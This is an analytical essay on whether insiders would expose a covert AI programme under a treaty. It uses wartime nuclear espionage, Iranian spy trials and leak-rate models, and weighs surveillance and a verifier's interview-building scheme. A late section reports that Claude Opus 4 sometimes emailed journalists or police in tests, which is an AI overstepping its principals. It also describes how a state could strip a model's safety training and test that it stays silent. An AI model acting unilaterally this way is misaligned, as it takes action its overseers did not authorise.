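Jones set out the case for believing the report in July 1940, eight months after it arrived. He reasoned that either Germany had planted it to seem as advanced as Britain, or the author was a genuine opponent of the regime. By then the British had independently discovered German navigation beams, which made the report's other claims more plausible. The author had also given away a useful tube and had never tried to profit from the contact. Jones later called the report probably the best single one of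 the war from any source, though he thought codebreaking and aerial photographs contributed more overall.

Mayer was plainly trying to help Germany's enemy. He recommended the air force's research station at Rechlin as a target for bombers and named Peenemünde, where Germany was developing new weapons. British bombers attacked Peenemünde in August 1943, after other sources had shown its importance, and killed hundreds of foreign forced labourers as well as German staff.

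The Gestapo arrested Mayer in 1943 for political offences, and he spent the rest of the war in concentration camps, but the Nazis never learned about the report. Jones discovered his identity in the 1950s and kept it secret until 1989, after Mayer's death. Anonymity probably saved Mayer's life, but because of it nobody in London could ask him about the bomber figures.

### Paul Rosbaud

Rosbaud was an Austrian metallurgist who advised the scientific publisher Springer in Berlin. He had no post in a weapons programme, but his work gave him a reason to visit scientists all over Germany and ask what they were doing. In 1938 he took his Jewish wife and their daughter to safety in Britain. He could have stayed with them, but he returned to Germany to work against the regime.

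Rosbaud was a recruited spy rather than a whistleblower, because the MI6 station chief in Berlin ran him as an agent. Once the war had closed the direct routes, couriers from XU, a Norwegian resistance organisation, carried many of his reports. Norwegian students at German technical colleges took some of them to occupied Norway, and the reports then went on to Sweden. On one route, airport mechanics in Berlin and Oslo hid microfilm aboard aircraft. Much of this comes from Arnold Kramish's 1986 biography, *The Griffin*, and the details are hard to check because MI6 keeps its agents' files closed.

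Rosbaud reported on the V-2 rocket and told the British that the German atomic project was not succeeding. A report that a programme is failing is harder to confirm than the address of a secret site, because the source may not know about the part that is going well. British analysts had other evidence and reached the same conclusion, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic project, wanted proof. He sent a scientific team behind the advancing armies, and in November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. Rosbaud's information was good, but his allies did not fully trust it until they had captured these papers.

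### The message Fritz Reiche carried

Fritz Houtermans, a German physicist and communist, had reason to hate both the Nazi and Soviet governments. He fled the Nazis and later moved to the Soviet Union, where the secret police arrested him in 1937 and tortured him into confessing that he was a German spy. In 1940 the Soviet authorities handed him over to the Gestapo. The physicist Max von Laue got him released, and he found work in a private laboratory near Berlin.

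Reiche, a Jewish physicist who had lost his university chair in 1933, left Berlin for the United States with his wife and daughter in March 1941. According to *Fritz Reiche and the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars* (Bederson, 2005), Houtermans had him memorise a warning that the German government was serious about making atomic bombs and that American scientists should speed up their work. Reiche was also to say that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the project, was trying to slow it down but could not resist the pressure much longer.

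Reiche repeated this in Princeton to a group that included Eugene Wigner, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe. Few audiences could have been better qualified, yet the message seems to have had no significant effect on them. Reiche's son later claimed that it helped prompt Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, but Bederson points out that Einstein signed the letter in August 1939, almost two years before Reiche arrived.

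The response was weak partly because the main point was not new. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, says that by April 1940 the American government's uranium committee had already heard that Germany had set aside a large part of a Berlin institute for uranium research. The new claims were about how determined the Germans were and what Heisenberg wanted, and nobody in Princeton could check either.

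Houtermans's claims have not held up well. *fission research*, a history page from the American Institute of Physics, notes that Germany had not achieved a chain reaction by the end of the war. Most researchers also doubt that Heisenberg was sabotaging the project. Houtermans honestly reported what he believed, but if the Americans had acted on his message, they would have raced harder against a programme that was making little progress. They could not send inspectors to Berlin, so they could act on a warning only by speeding up their own work.

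Insiders who stay in place also usually have to keep doing their jobs, and may do them well. Houtermans kept contributing to German research. In August 1941 he wrote a report on chain reactions for his laboratory, and it went to members of the German atomic project. According to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (Tucci, 2024), the physicist Edoardo Amaldi later considered the report extremely original because it predicted that plutonium would be a practical alternative to rare uranium-235 and that a bomb was possible. Amaldi thought it had little influence only because it never reached the political and military leadership.

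### The Manhattan Project

The American project stayed secret for three years, although at its peak in June 1944 it employed about 129,000 people, most of them construction workers. Groves relied on compartmentalisation. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted dials for whole shifts without knowing that the machines were separating uranium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held weekly meetings where scientists could discuss the whole problem, because he thought this would speed up their work.

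Manhattan Project security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, mostly loose talk, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Some leaks were public. In March 1944 a *Cleveland Press* columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico described a secret city run by Oppenheimer, though he guessed its purpose wrongly. Government censors asked other newspapers not to repeat the story, and there is no sign that Germany noticed it.

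The investigators missed the most important leaks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* names at least seven people in the atomic programme who spied for the Soviet Union, and none was caught before the war ended. The article blames rivalry between security agencies and a shortage of talent, which forced the project to hire people it might otherwise have rejected. It also argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. In 1943 the secretary of war persuaded Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in the war industries, to stop asking about the project's plants. A worker who complained to Congress would have had little chance of being heard.

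The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before Hiroshima. He was a Pole who came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he heard that Germany had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He disproved the main claims, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve and published a full account only in 1985.

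Rotblat lost faith in the project and gave up his job over it, but he kept its secrets. That is discouraging for a treaty that relies on insiders, although he had no treaty to invoke and no inspectors to approach.

### Why the spies chose Moscow

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were the two most important spies at Los Alamos. Fuchs was a German communist refugee in Britain. He told a German Communist Party leader there that he was doing atomic research, and he kept passing secrets after the British sent him to America. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to the KGB's files, he explained that the Soviet Union should not arrive at a peace conference as "a power subjected to blackmail".

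The two men could have tried to go public, but editors were following government requests not to mention atomic research. A published story would also have informed Germany and Japan, which neither man wanted. The Soviet secret service could meet them privately, send couriers and ask follow-up questions. It had its own reasons to protect their names, and its government could use what they provided to build a bomb. The public could not have used a bomb design, and a protest movement would have been almost impossible to organise during the war.

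The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the project, urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. That September the two leaders agreed to investigate Bohr's activities and make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. A famous scientist with access to both leaders could not get the secret shared lawfully, so a 19-year-old had little reason to try that route.

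The Soviet Union was an ally, which probably also mattered. Fuchs and Hall could believe that they were helping the fight against Hitler, and no insider is known to have told Germany or Japan about the bomb. Hall never faced trial, but the alliance limited Fuchs's punishment. After he confessed in 1950, a British court gave him 14 years, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that had not been an enemy.

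Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Fuchs and Hall each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting it from two sources helped convince Soviet scientists that it was not American disinformation, and the Soviet Union copied the design for its first test in 1949. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that espionage probably brought that test forward, though the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

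The article also warns that spying could make an AI race more dangerous. A leading project with a large lead can spend time on safety, while theft shrinks the lead and makes the rivals more hostile. People who worry about AI safety may therefore have good reason to oppose spying, whichever side it helps. This is a serious objection to sending reports to a rival government, but it applies mainly to designs and model weights. The engineer's address and chip count would not help anyone train a model, though an intelligence officer who received them might then ask her for the weights.

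### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a closer parallel to the engineer's case, because it belonged to a treaty with working inspectors when the war began. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The 12-day war ended with a ceasefire on 24 June.

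On 25 June the Iranian parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and on 2 July the president put the law into force. The law barred inspections unless Iran's Supreme National Security Council approved them. The agency's remaining inspectors left Iran two days later. A few returned in August to watch the refuelling of a power reactor, and in September the two sides agreed on a procedure for resuming other inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement in November, before inspectors had returned to the bombed sites. During these months, inspectors could not have visited one of those sites to check a tip about it.

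Iranian officials and newspapers also accused the agency of spying. They claimed it had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, which killed more than a dozen of them during the war. One member of parliament said guards had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes. The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* said the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, should be tried and executed. The agency denies spying, and no outsider has confirmed the claims about the names or the shoes.

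There were some grounds for the suspicion, though. The agency had used documents that Israel stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and the attack came one day after the board's vote. American intelligence had also used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather information for itself in the 1990s.

In late June Iran's parliament passed a bill to make intelligence work for Israel, the United States or other hostile states punishable by death as "corruption on earth". The Guardian Council, which vets legislation, sent the bill back because parts were too vague. An amended version became law in October.

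Iran has hanged several men for spying for Israel since the war began. The case with the clearest nuclear connection is that of Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear researcher executed in August 2025. The judiciary said he had given Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, information about a scientist whom Israel killed in the war. In a confession on state television, he said he had met Mossad officers in Vienna. The IAEA has its headquarters there, so any Iranian scientist who visits on treaty business could now attract suspicion.

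Babak Shahbazi, whom Iran hanged that September, was a contractor who installed industrial cooling equipment, a job much like the engineer's. The judiciary said he had used this work to collect information on data centres and security sites for Mossad. Human rights activists said interrogators had tortured him into a false confession, and that his real offence was writing to Ukraine's president to offer help against Russia.

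The executions have continued in 2026. On 19 September Iran announced that it had hanged Hossein Pedaran for giving Mossad information about military sites in Isfahan province, according to Reuters' *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel’s Mossad, judiciary says* (2026). The judiciary's news agency said that he had done it for money. It also said that he had confessed and that Israel had bombed the missile sites he described, according to Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran executes man accused of sharing missile-site intelligence with Israel* (2026) reported that he allegedly used WhatsApp to talk to a man called "Ben" with a Dutch telephone number. The sites held missiles, so the case did not concern the nuclear treaty.

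Iran announced these executions itself, but almost all the information about what the three men did comes from the courts that condemned them. Israel certainly had informants or agents in Iran, since Mossad released film of its operatives launching weapons from inside the country, but that does not show that Vadi, Shahbazi or Pedaran was one of them. A government embarrassed by such a failure has a strong incentive to find culprits quickly. The charges all name Mossad as the recipient and none describes a report to the IAEA, so these cases cannot show how Iran would treat someone who wrote only to the inspectors. After the accusations against Grossi, an Iranian insider would be unwise to expect the courts to treat reporting to the IAEA very differently from reporting to Mossad.

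### Who still reports during a war?

Mayer planned to keep writing after he left Oslo. He asked a Danish colleague to pass letters between him and a friend in England, but Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940 and closed that route. Reiche left Germany only seven months before it banned Jews from emigrating. In both cases the insider depended on a neutral country and a permitted journey, and could not count on either remaining available for long.

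War also turns other people against an insider. Iranian police said they had detained 21,000 suspects during the 12-day war, helped by tips from the public. About 260 were suspected of spying. Most of the 21,000 may have done nothing wrong, but the number suggests how readily people report their neighbours in wartime.

A few people become more willing to talk in wartime. Mayer decided to pass on information after the invasion of Poland, and Rosbaud gave up a safe life in Britain to work against the Nazis. But both wanted their government to lose the war and sent information to help defeat it. They probably would not have taken such risks to report a breach of a technical limit on weapons.

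The engineer is different because she may want her country to win and still think the training run is illegal and dangerous. In peacetime she might well write to the inspectors. Rotblat is perhaps the most like her of the people in these wartime cases, and he told nobody.

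## How likely is a covert AI programme to leak?

Rotblat kept quiet, but a treaty may need only one insider to talk, if that person reaches someone who can act. The chance of at least one report depends on how many people know about the violation, how long it lasts and the leak rate. Nobody has measured the leak rate of a covert AI programme, and estimates from other secrets differ more than a hundredfold. At the lowest estimate, a programme would almost certainly stay hidden for years, while at the highest it might well come out.

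### Who would know?

Developers' lists of contributors show roughly how many people it took to build a leading model released in 2023 or 2024. Baker and colleagues give 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists mostly leave out the people who built the data centres, supplied the chips or approved the budgets. They also include people who did a small part of the work and may have known little about the rest.

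Different violations would be visible to different people. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks, two on what a state declares and two on what it leaves out. A state could try to cheat on any of them.

| Violation | Staff who might notice | What they might see |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing a declared training run | Researchers and engineers who worked on it | A declaration that does not match the run they remember |
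| Faking a declared model's test results | Staff who test models | Scores from tests they never ran |
| Doing undeclared work at a known data centre | Operators, network and power engineers | Chips that are busy when the records say they are idle |
| Running a hidden data centre | Builders, suppliers, guards, cooling engineers, budget officials | AI chips in a building that is supposed to hold something else |

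The first two violations involve a few people who understand a lot about the programme. A hidden data centre involves many more people, but most of them, like the cooling engineer, see only the building and the machines.

Scher suggests making it harder for declared companies to cheat by having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way or planned. A company that cheated would then have to find five people willing to lie, or keep five people ignorant and hope none of them found out.

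Recruitment could also give a programme away. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. If there are 20,000, a programme that hired 500 would take one in forty, and their colleagues might notice that they had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals, and correctly inferred that it had become secret.

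### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)),

where L is the probability that the secret has come out, t is the time in years, N is the number of people who know, p is the leak rate and exp is the exponential function. The leak rate covers accidents as well as deliberate reports.

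In Grimes's formula, each of N people talks in a given year with probability p, so the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this chance as the average number of leaks per year. He then assumes that leaks happen at random and independently, so the chance of getting through t years without one is exp(−t × the yearly average). L, the chance of at least one leak in that time, is 1 minus this. When the risk is small, L is close to N × p × t, so doubling the staff, the leak rate or the duration roughly doubles it.

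Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | Who exposed it | People | Years | Leak rate, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance | Edward Snowden | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | Peter Buxtun | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
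| Unscientific forensic tests at the FBI | Frederic Whitehurst | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 per million, as the best case for conspirators. The arithmetic is right, but the rate depends heavily on the 30,000 people in the first row, who were the NSA's entire staff. Grimes acknowledges that far fewer would have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew enough to expose it, the rate would be about 410 per million. The Tuskegee figure has the same problem, since 6,700 is a modern count of officers in the whole Public Health Service. The Tuskegee study is also an odd example of a secret, because its doctors published results in medical journals for decades.

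The sample is also biased in the other direction, because all three secrets came out, which makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes concedes this but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. Nobody can check whether they do, because that would require data on secrets that have not come out.

The model also has mathematical faults. In one of Grimes's graphs, the probability that the secret has been exposed rises for some decades and then falls as the conspirators die. This is impossible, because an exposed secret stays exposed. The error arises because the model applies the number of people still alive at a given time to the whole period up to then, so it does not affect a programme whose staff stays the same size. The journal, *PLOS ONE*, later published a correction to the paper.

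The other fault is that Grimes uses a probability, which cannot exceed 1, as the average number of leaks per year. His formula therefore caps that average at one, however many people know the secret. This is why he calculates that the moon-landing hoax, with 411,000 supposed conspirators, would take 3.68 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Using the number of people multiplied by each person's annual chance of leaking would give about 1.8 years. For a few hundred people with a low leak rate, the two methods give almost the same answer.

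### From old secrets to an AI programme

Suppose 500 people know about a covert AI programme that runs for three years. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance of a leak is about 0.6%. With 5,000 people, it is about 6%. The rate would have to be about 525 per million, well over 100 times Grimes's lowest, for the chance of a leak to reach 50% with 500 people.

Biopreparat gives an even lower rate. It had about 35,000 staff for 15 years before Pasechnik defected. That is one decisive defector in 525,000 person-years, or roughly 2 per million person-years. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event, and the usual 95% range runs from about 0.05 to 11 per million. The table shows the chance of a leak within three years at each rate.

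| People who know | Biopreparat, 2 per million | Grimes's lowest, 4 per million | Grimes's highest, 245 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 6% | 88% |

Most of the gap between the columns may come from how we count the people who know. At Biopreparat's Vector institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know the work's purpose. If the same share applied throughout the agency, about 250 people knew officially, and one defector in 15 years is a rate of about 270 per million people a year. This is close to the FBI figure, the only one of Grimes's three that is also based on a fairly small group. The match could be a coincidence, and many uncleared employees guessed the truth anyway. Still, the rate for an average employee doesn't suit a group in which everyone understands the secret. If all 500 people in the AI programme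 understood it, the chance of a leak in three years might be nearer 30% than 0.3%.

Grimes's method also leaves out leaks that the public never hears about. The Manhattan Project had at least seven Soviet spies, or at least 18 per million person-years, even if it employed its peak workforce of 129,000 for three years. That is more than four times Grimes's lowest rate, yet the public learned nothing from the spies until after the war. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national AI project would need, calls it almost certain that China has penetrated the leading American AI companies. A rival's intelligence service might therefore learn of a covert programme long before the treaty's inspectors do. It might keep this secret so that its source can keep copying the research.

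One leak may not be enough. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on how an AI company might hide very rapid progress, says a researcher's post announcing a breakthrough probably wouldn't convince many people, since they hear exaggerated claims about AI all the time. One reader added that a company could spread false leaks so that nobody would believe a true one. If governments acted only after two separate reports, the 29% in the table would fall to about 5%, and the 6% to less than 0.2%.

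Assuming that each insider decides independently whether to leak makes a leak look more likely than it is. Insiders react to what happens to their colleagues. An arrest can deter everyone in a building from talking, while a respected colleague's resignation can prompt several people to talk at once. Leaks therefore tend to cluster, so for the same average number of leaks, more programmes have none.

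### Would people who fear the AI talk more?

Staff who think an AI model might escape human control have to worry about their own children, which may give them a motive to leak that Biopreparat's scientists mostly lacked. A scientist making plague weapons could believe that the weapons would never be used, or would kill only foreigners.

There is some evidence that such worries make people talk. *Anonymous Sources*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), counts 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. That year's anonymous disclosures outnumbered all the named cases AIWI had documented in nearly a decade. If the 16 came from a pool of 20,000 people, the leak rate was 800 per million people a year, almost 200 times Grimes's lowest rate. At that rate, a programme of 500 people would have about a 63% chance of leaking within three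 years.

That is probably far too high for a military programme in wartime. The pool of 20,000 is a guess, and the sources worked in an open industry where people change jobs often and the usual risk of talking is a lawsuit. A covert programme would also attract different people. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The researchers who carried on would tend to be those who feared the technology least, or who thought their country had to build it first. Many scientists went to Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb, and a wartime government could make the same argument about an enemy's AI.

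### Vetting and surveillance of staff

A state can lower the leak rate by choosing its staff carefully and watching them. AI companies have started to do some of this for commercial reasons. OpenAI used a mild form of compartmentalisation while developing its o1 model. Only people it had admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices, the Financial Times reported in July 2025.

*America's Superintelligence Project* calls for much tighter security. It warns of a late race in which labs are "unable, for cultural and economic reasons, to embrace the security culture" that the technology needs. It proposes a national project with new data centres, security designed in from the start and an active effort to disrupt rivals' projects. The measures that would stop a Chinese spy in such a project would also stop an American whistleblower, because both need to get information out of the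 building. Advocates of an AI treaty who also want tighter security at the labs have to accept some loss of insider reporting.

Lie detectors are less useful than their reputation suggests. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown that they work for screening. In Defense One (2025), a CIA veteran who took about a dozen tests in 27 years argued that they may discourage staff from speaking frankly inside the agency and waste investigators' time without stopping leaks.

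Potential leakers are hard to identify partly because very few people in any workplace are planning to leak. Suppose one employee out of 500 intends to report the programme, and a test flags 80% of such people but also 15% of everyone else. It will probably flag the one, along with about 75 loyal colleagues. A ruthless government could remove all 76, but it would lose scarce experts and create 75 people who know the secret and have a grievance. Grimes considered a similar case, in which half the conspirators disappear every five years. If the rest stay just as loyal, the risk of a leak falls. But he thought the survivors were more likely to panic, and when he let the leak rate rise to reflect this, exposure became much more likely.

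Verifiers can make recruiting for a covert programme riskier. Scher proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to join. Researchers approached by a real covert programme would then have reason to suspect a sting. This would work better against a company or a small group of researchers than against a government, which can approach its own citizens through official channels.

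Leaders can also get more insiders to report wrongdoing by ordering them to. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. Their answers ran to almost 700 pages, which suggests that many insiders knew about wrongdoing and would describe it once a superior told them to. Scher wants world leaders to give similar orders about banned AI research. A leader who has secretly approved the research might also issue the order for show, but insiders might take it seriously and report the research.

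### When AI systems replace the researchers

Automation could reduce the number of insiders more than any vetting programme. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* presents a scenario in which a few research scientists direct thousands of AI workers. To explain why this would help with secrecy, it describes a researcher on a secret North Korean project who cannot leave the site for years, faces repeated interrogations and has every conversation recorded. Such conditions are expensive and slow people down, but a company can impose them on AI systems almost for free, since it can store everything they read and write, erase their memories and stop them from leaving.

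If automation cut the staff from 500 to 50, the chance of a leak within three years would fall from 29% to 4% at Grimes's highest rate. The people left would probably be more senior and more committed, so each might also be less likely to leak.

The essay suggests that AI systems could also monitor every computer in the company and profile the remaining employees, so that likely whistleblowers never work on anything sensitive. AI might make compartmentalisation easier too. An assistant with access to all the project's information could give each researcher only the facts needed for the task at hand, which might avoid the delays that worried Oppenheimer at Los Alamos.

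Dismissing hundreds of researchers would attract attention. The essay suggests that the company could instead move them to other teams, or say that it wants a smaller and more talented staff. It still concludes that such a secret is somewhat unlikely, partly because the computing power and energy would be hard to hide and foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants AI companies to publish how far they have automated their own research. This would at least let outsiders see how many human witnesses were left.

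Most of the remaining witnesses would probably be people like the cooling engineer, who can tell inspectors where the site is but not what its chips are computing.

### Could the AI systems report instead?

AI systems that do the research see the code, the data and the size of the training run, so they would have more information than most human insiders have had. One proposal is therefore to train them to report serious violations to the verifier.

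Some models already behave this way. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes email journalists or the police in tests where it saw evidence of serious wrongdoing, had access to email and had instructions to act boldly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company tells the model to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could do a lot of harm. If a model had a billion conversations a day and raised a false alarm in one out of a million, it would send 1,000 false reports daily.

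The more basic weakness is that a covert programme controls its own models. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. A state could do the same to a model trained to report violations, or train its own model without teaching it to report them. It could also stage fake violations to check that the model did not report them, and disconnect the data centre from the internet. Running more copies of the model would not help either, because they are likely to behave alike, whereas human insiders each decide for themselves whether to report. The state would therefore need to remove the training only once.

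Reporting by AI systems could work better where the violator does not control the model. A firm that supplies chillers might ask a commercial assistant to design cooling for a refrigerated warehouse, and the assistant might notice that the heat load looks like a data centre's. But an assistant that reports this could report any of its customers. Governments would therefore have a good reason to ban foreign assistants from sensitive work, and in a war many would do so at once.

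In Scher's more limited version, an AI system would read all the code at declared companies and tell inspectors only whether it had found banned research, without revealing trade secrets. Monitoring AI workers this way raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human ones. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system reviewed everything, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not sabotaging the checks. The system could not review code in a warehouse that the state had never declared.

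### Hidden chips in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, tried to estimate how large a covert programme could be. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which describes a scenario, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips.

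A reader's comment under *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's post on further research, quotes an estimate from the project's supplement on covert projects. By that estimate, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that the chips are found later.

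A programme with so small a share of the computing power would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio held for the next factor of ten, a programme with 1% of the computing power would take about 36 times as long, with a range of 12 to 64. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project's own estimate for the hidden chips is somewhere over a decade.

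A slow programme gives insiders more time to talk. Over ten years, a secret shared by 500 people would have a 2% chance of leaking at Grimes's lowest rate and a 69% chance at his highest. The number of insiders would probably be larger. At 10,000 chips per site, 1.5 million chips would fill 150 sites. If each site had 20 staff, which is only a guess, 3,000 people would know that something was there. The chance of a leak in ten years would then be about 11% at the lowest rate and over 99% at the highest. Limits on chips therefore make reports from insiders more likely, because a state that is short of chips has to keep its secret for longer.

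The AI Futures Project is not very confident in its estimates. It says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve the analysis a good deal. It hopes reliable lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data will eventually make such projects easier to find.

The philosopher Tom Davidson has pointed out that a company or government could cheat faster by using banned algorithms on chips it already had. Plan A lets the world's declared computing power keep growing while restricting what companies may do with it, and it makes them publish new algorithms even when the authorities then ban their use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week. Even at 800 leaks per million people per year, a group of 500 would have only about a 0.6% chance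 of leaking in that time. An insider would therefore have to report the preparations, when the only evidence might be a plan.

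## How could an insider report when the state is watching?

Suppose the cooling engineer learns of the preparations in time and decides to tell the verifier. She has to make contact, write a message and get it to somebody trustworthy, and then the verifier has to act on it. The state can catch her at any of these stages. The last stage may be the most dangerous, because she has no say in what the inspectors do.

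*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at well-known cases, mostly American, and finds that only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. Anonymity is probably more common among whistleblowers in general, since people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. Between 57% and 67% of the 30 suffered retaliation. Half first complained inside their own organisation. For the engineer that would be a serious mistake, because she would be suspected at once if inspectors arrived later.

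### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption protects a message on its way between two devices. TLS, the system behind the padlock in a web browser, hides the contents. A VPN also hides the destination from the local network, and Tor passes traffic through several computers so no single one knows both the sender and the recipient. Baker and colleagues point out that nobody designed these tools for a person under a camera or on a compromised computer. The camera can record her words before the computer encrypts them, and a hidden program can copy every keystroke. The state could also block the message or change it on the way.

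Even if the encryption holds, using it can attract attention. Her internet provider can often tell that she is connecting to Tor, and few maintenance engineers have an innocent reason to do so. The CIA once hid a messaging system for its informants inside fake websites about subjects such as football. Around 2010 Iran worked out how to recognise the sites and arrested people who had used them. Baker and colleagues think Tor may still suit employees whom nobody watches closely. The engineer could be one of them in peacetime, but probably not once she has a pass to a secret army site.

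Meeting in person is getting harder too. Mulligan (2026) explains in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article for the CIA's journal, that following a trained intelligence officer used to take several teams, with vehicles and long waits, so only the most capable security services could do it regularly. Cameras and AI make it much cheaper. If an officer brushes past a stranger in the street, software could flag a possible handover, identify the stranger by her face and start tracking her. Because recordings last, a meeting that nobody noticed could come to light years later, when the insider falls under suspicion for some other reason.

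Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, expects the old methods to keep working for people who use them perfectly. People litter paper cups in every city, so no surveillance system can easily pick out the one with a memory card glued inside. But the person has to toss the cup away like rubbish, because AI may notice someone setting it down carefully. A security service can also check every cup that a known intelligence officer drops, so the method works only if nobody suspects either person. And the engineer has had no training. The article is mostly about what intelligence officers should do, so its picture of surveillance is partly a forecast.

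In some countries, any contact between an AI worker and a foreigner already looks like spying. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies can count as intelligence, according to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to prove its relevance* (2026). A Chinese security officer who reads that has good reason to treat an engineer's chat with an American as a recruitment attempt.

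### A building that everyone has to visit

Baker and colleagues propose making contact with the verifier compulsory, so that it no longer identifies whistleblowers. The verifier secures a building near the company's offices, and the agreement requires the inspected state to send relevant employees there regularly for short visits. The state knows who attends but not what they say, and because all visits last equally long, it cannot tell from the length of a visit who had a lot to say.

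Inside, the employee could check what her employer has declared. In a low-tech version, the employer loads a personal computer with information such as its training code and how it divides computing power between projects. She reads the parts that concern her own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen. The verifier may copy only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, to confirm that the employer is making the same claims elsewhere.

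The two sides agree beforehand on what an insider may disclose and what the verifier may ask. She can describe a violation in general terms and give the verifier enough to investigate, but she cannot hand over digital copies of models, data or code. If the verifier presses employees for trade secrets, they can tell their employer. This protects the company but also gives a hostile employer an excuse to question everyone about what happened inside.

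Visiting every employee of a large company would take a long time. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ about 100,000 people. With ten rooms and 20-minute visits, a verifier could see 240 people in an eight-hour day, so one round at such a company would take 417 working days. A round for 500 people would take just over two days. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on the most relevant employees. Some important groups are small enough to cover almost completely. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has between 100 and 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A state would probably need people like them to defeat the security features in AI chips.

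A cheating state could leave people off the list or send impostors. The verifier could compare the names with scientific publications and social media, and test whether visitors know what their jobs require. It could also check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Anyone in a doctored group could also report the deception.

These checks work much better for researchers than for the engineer. Chiller technicians don't publish papers, and she works in a building that the government never declared, so nobody would expect to see her on a list. She would get a visit only if the agreement covered suppliers' staff and her firm also serviced declared data centres. A careful government would use separate crews for declared and hidden sites, but it would then need to find more technicians for the hidden one.

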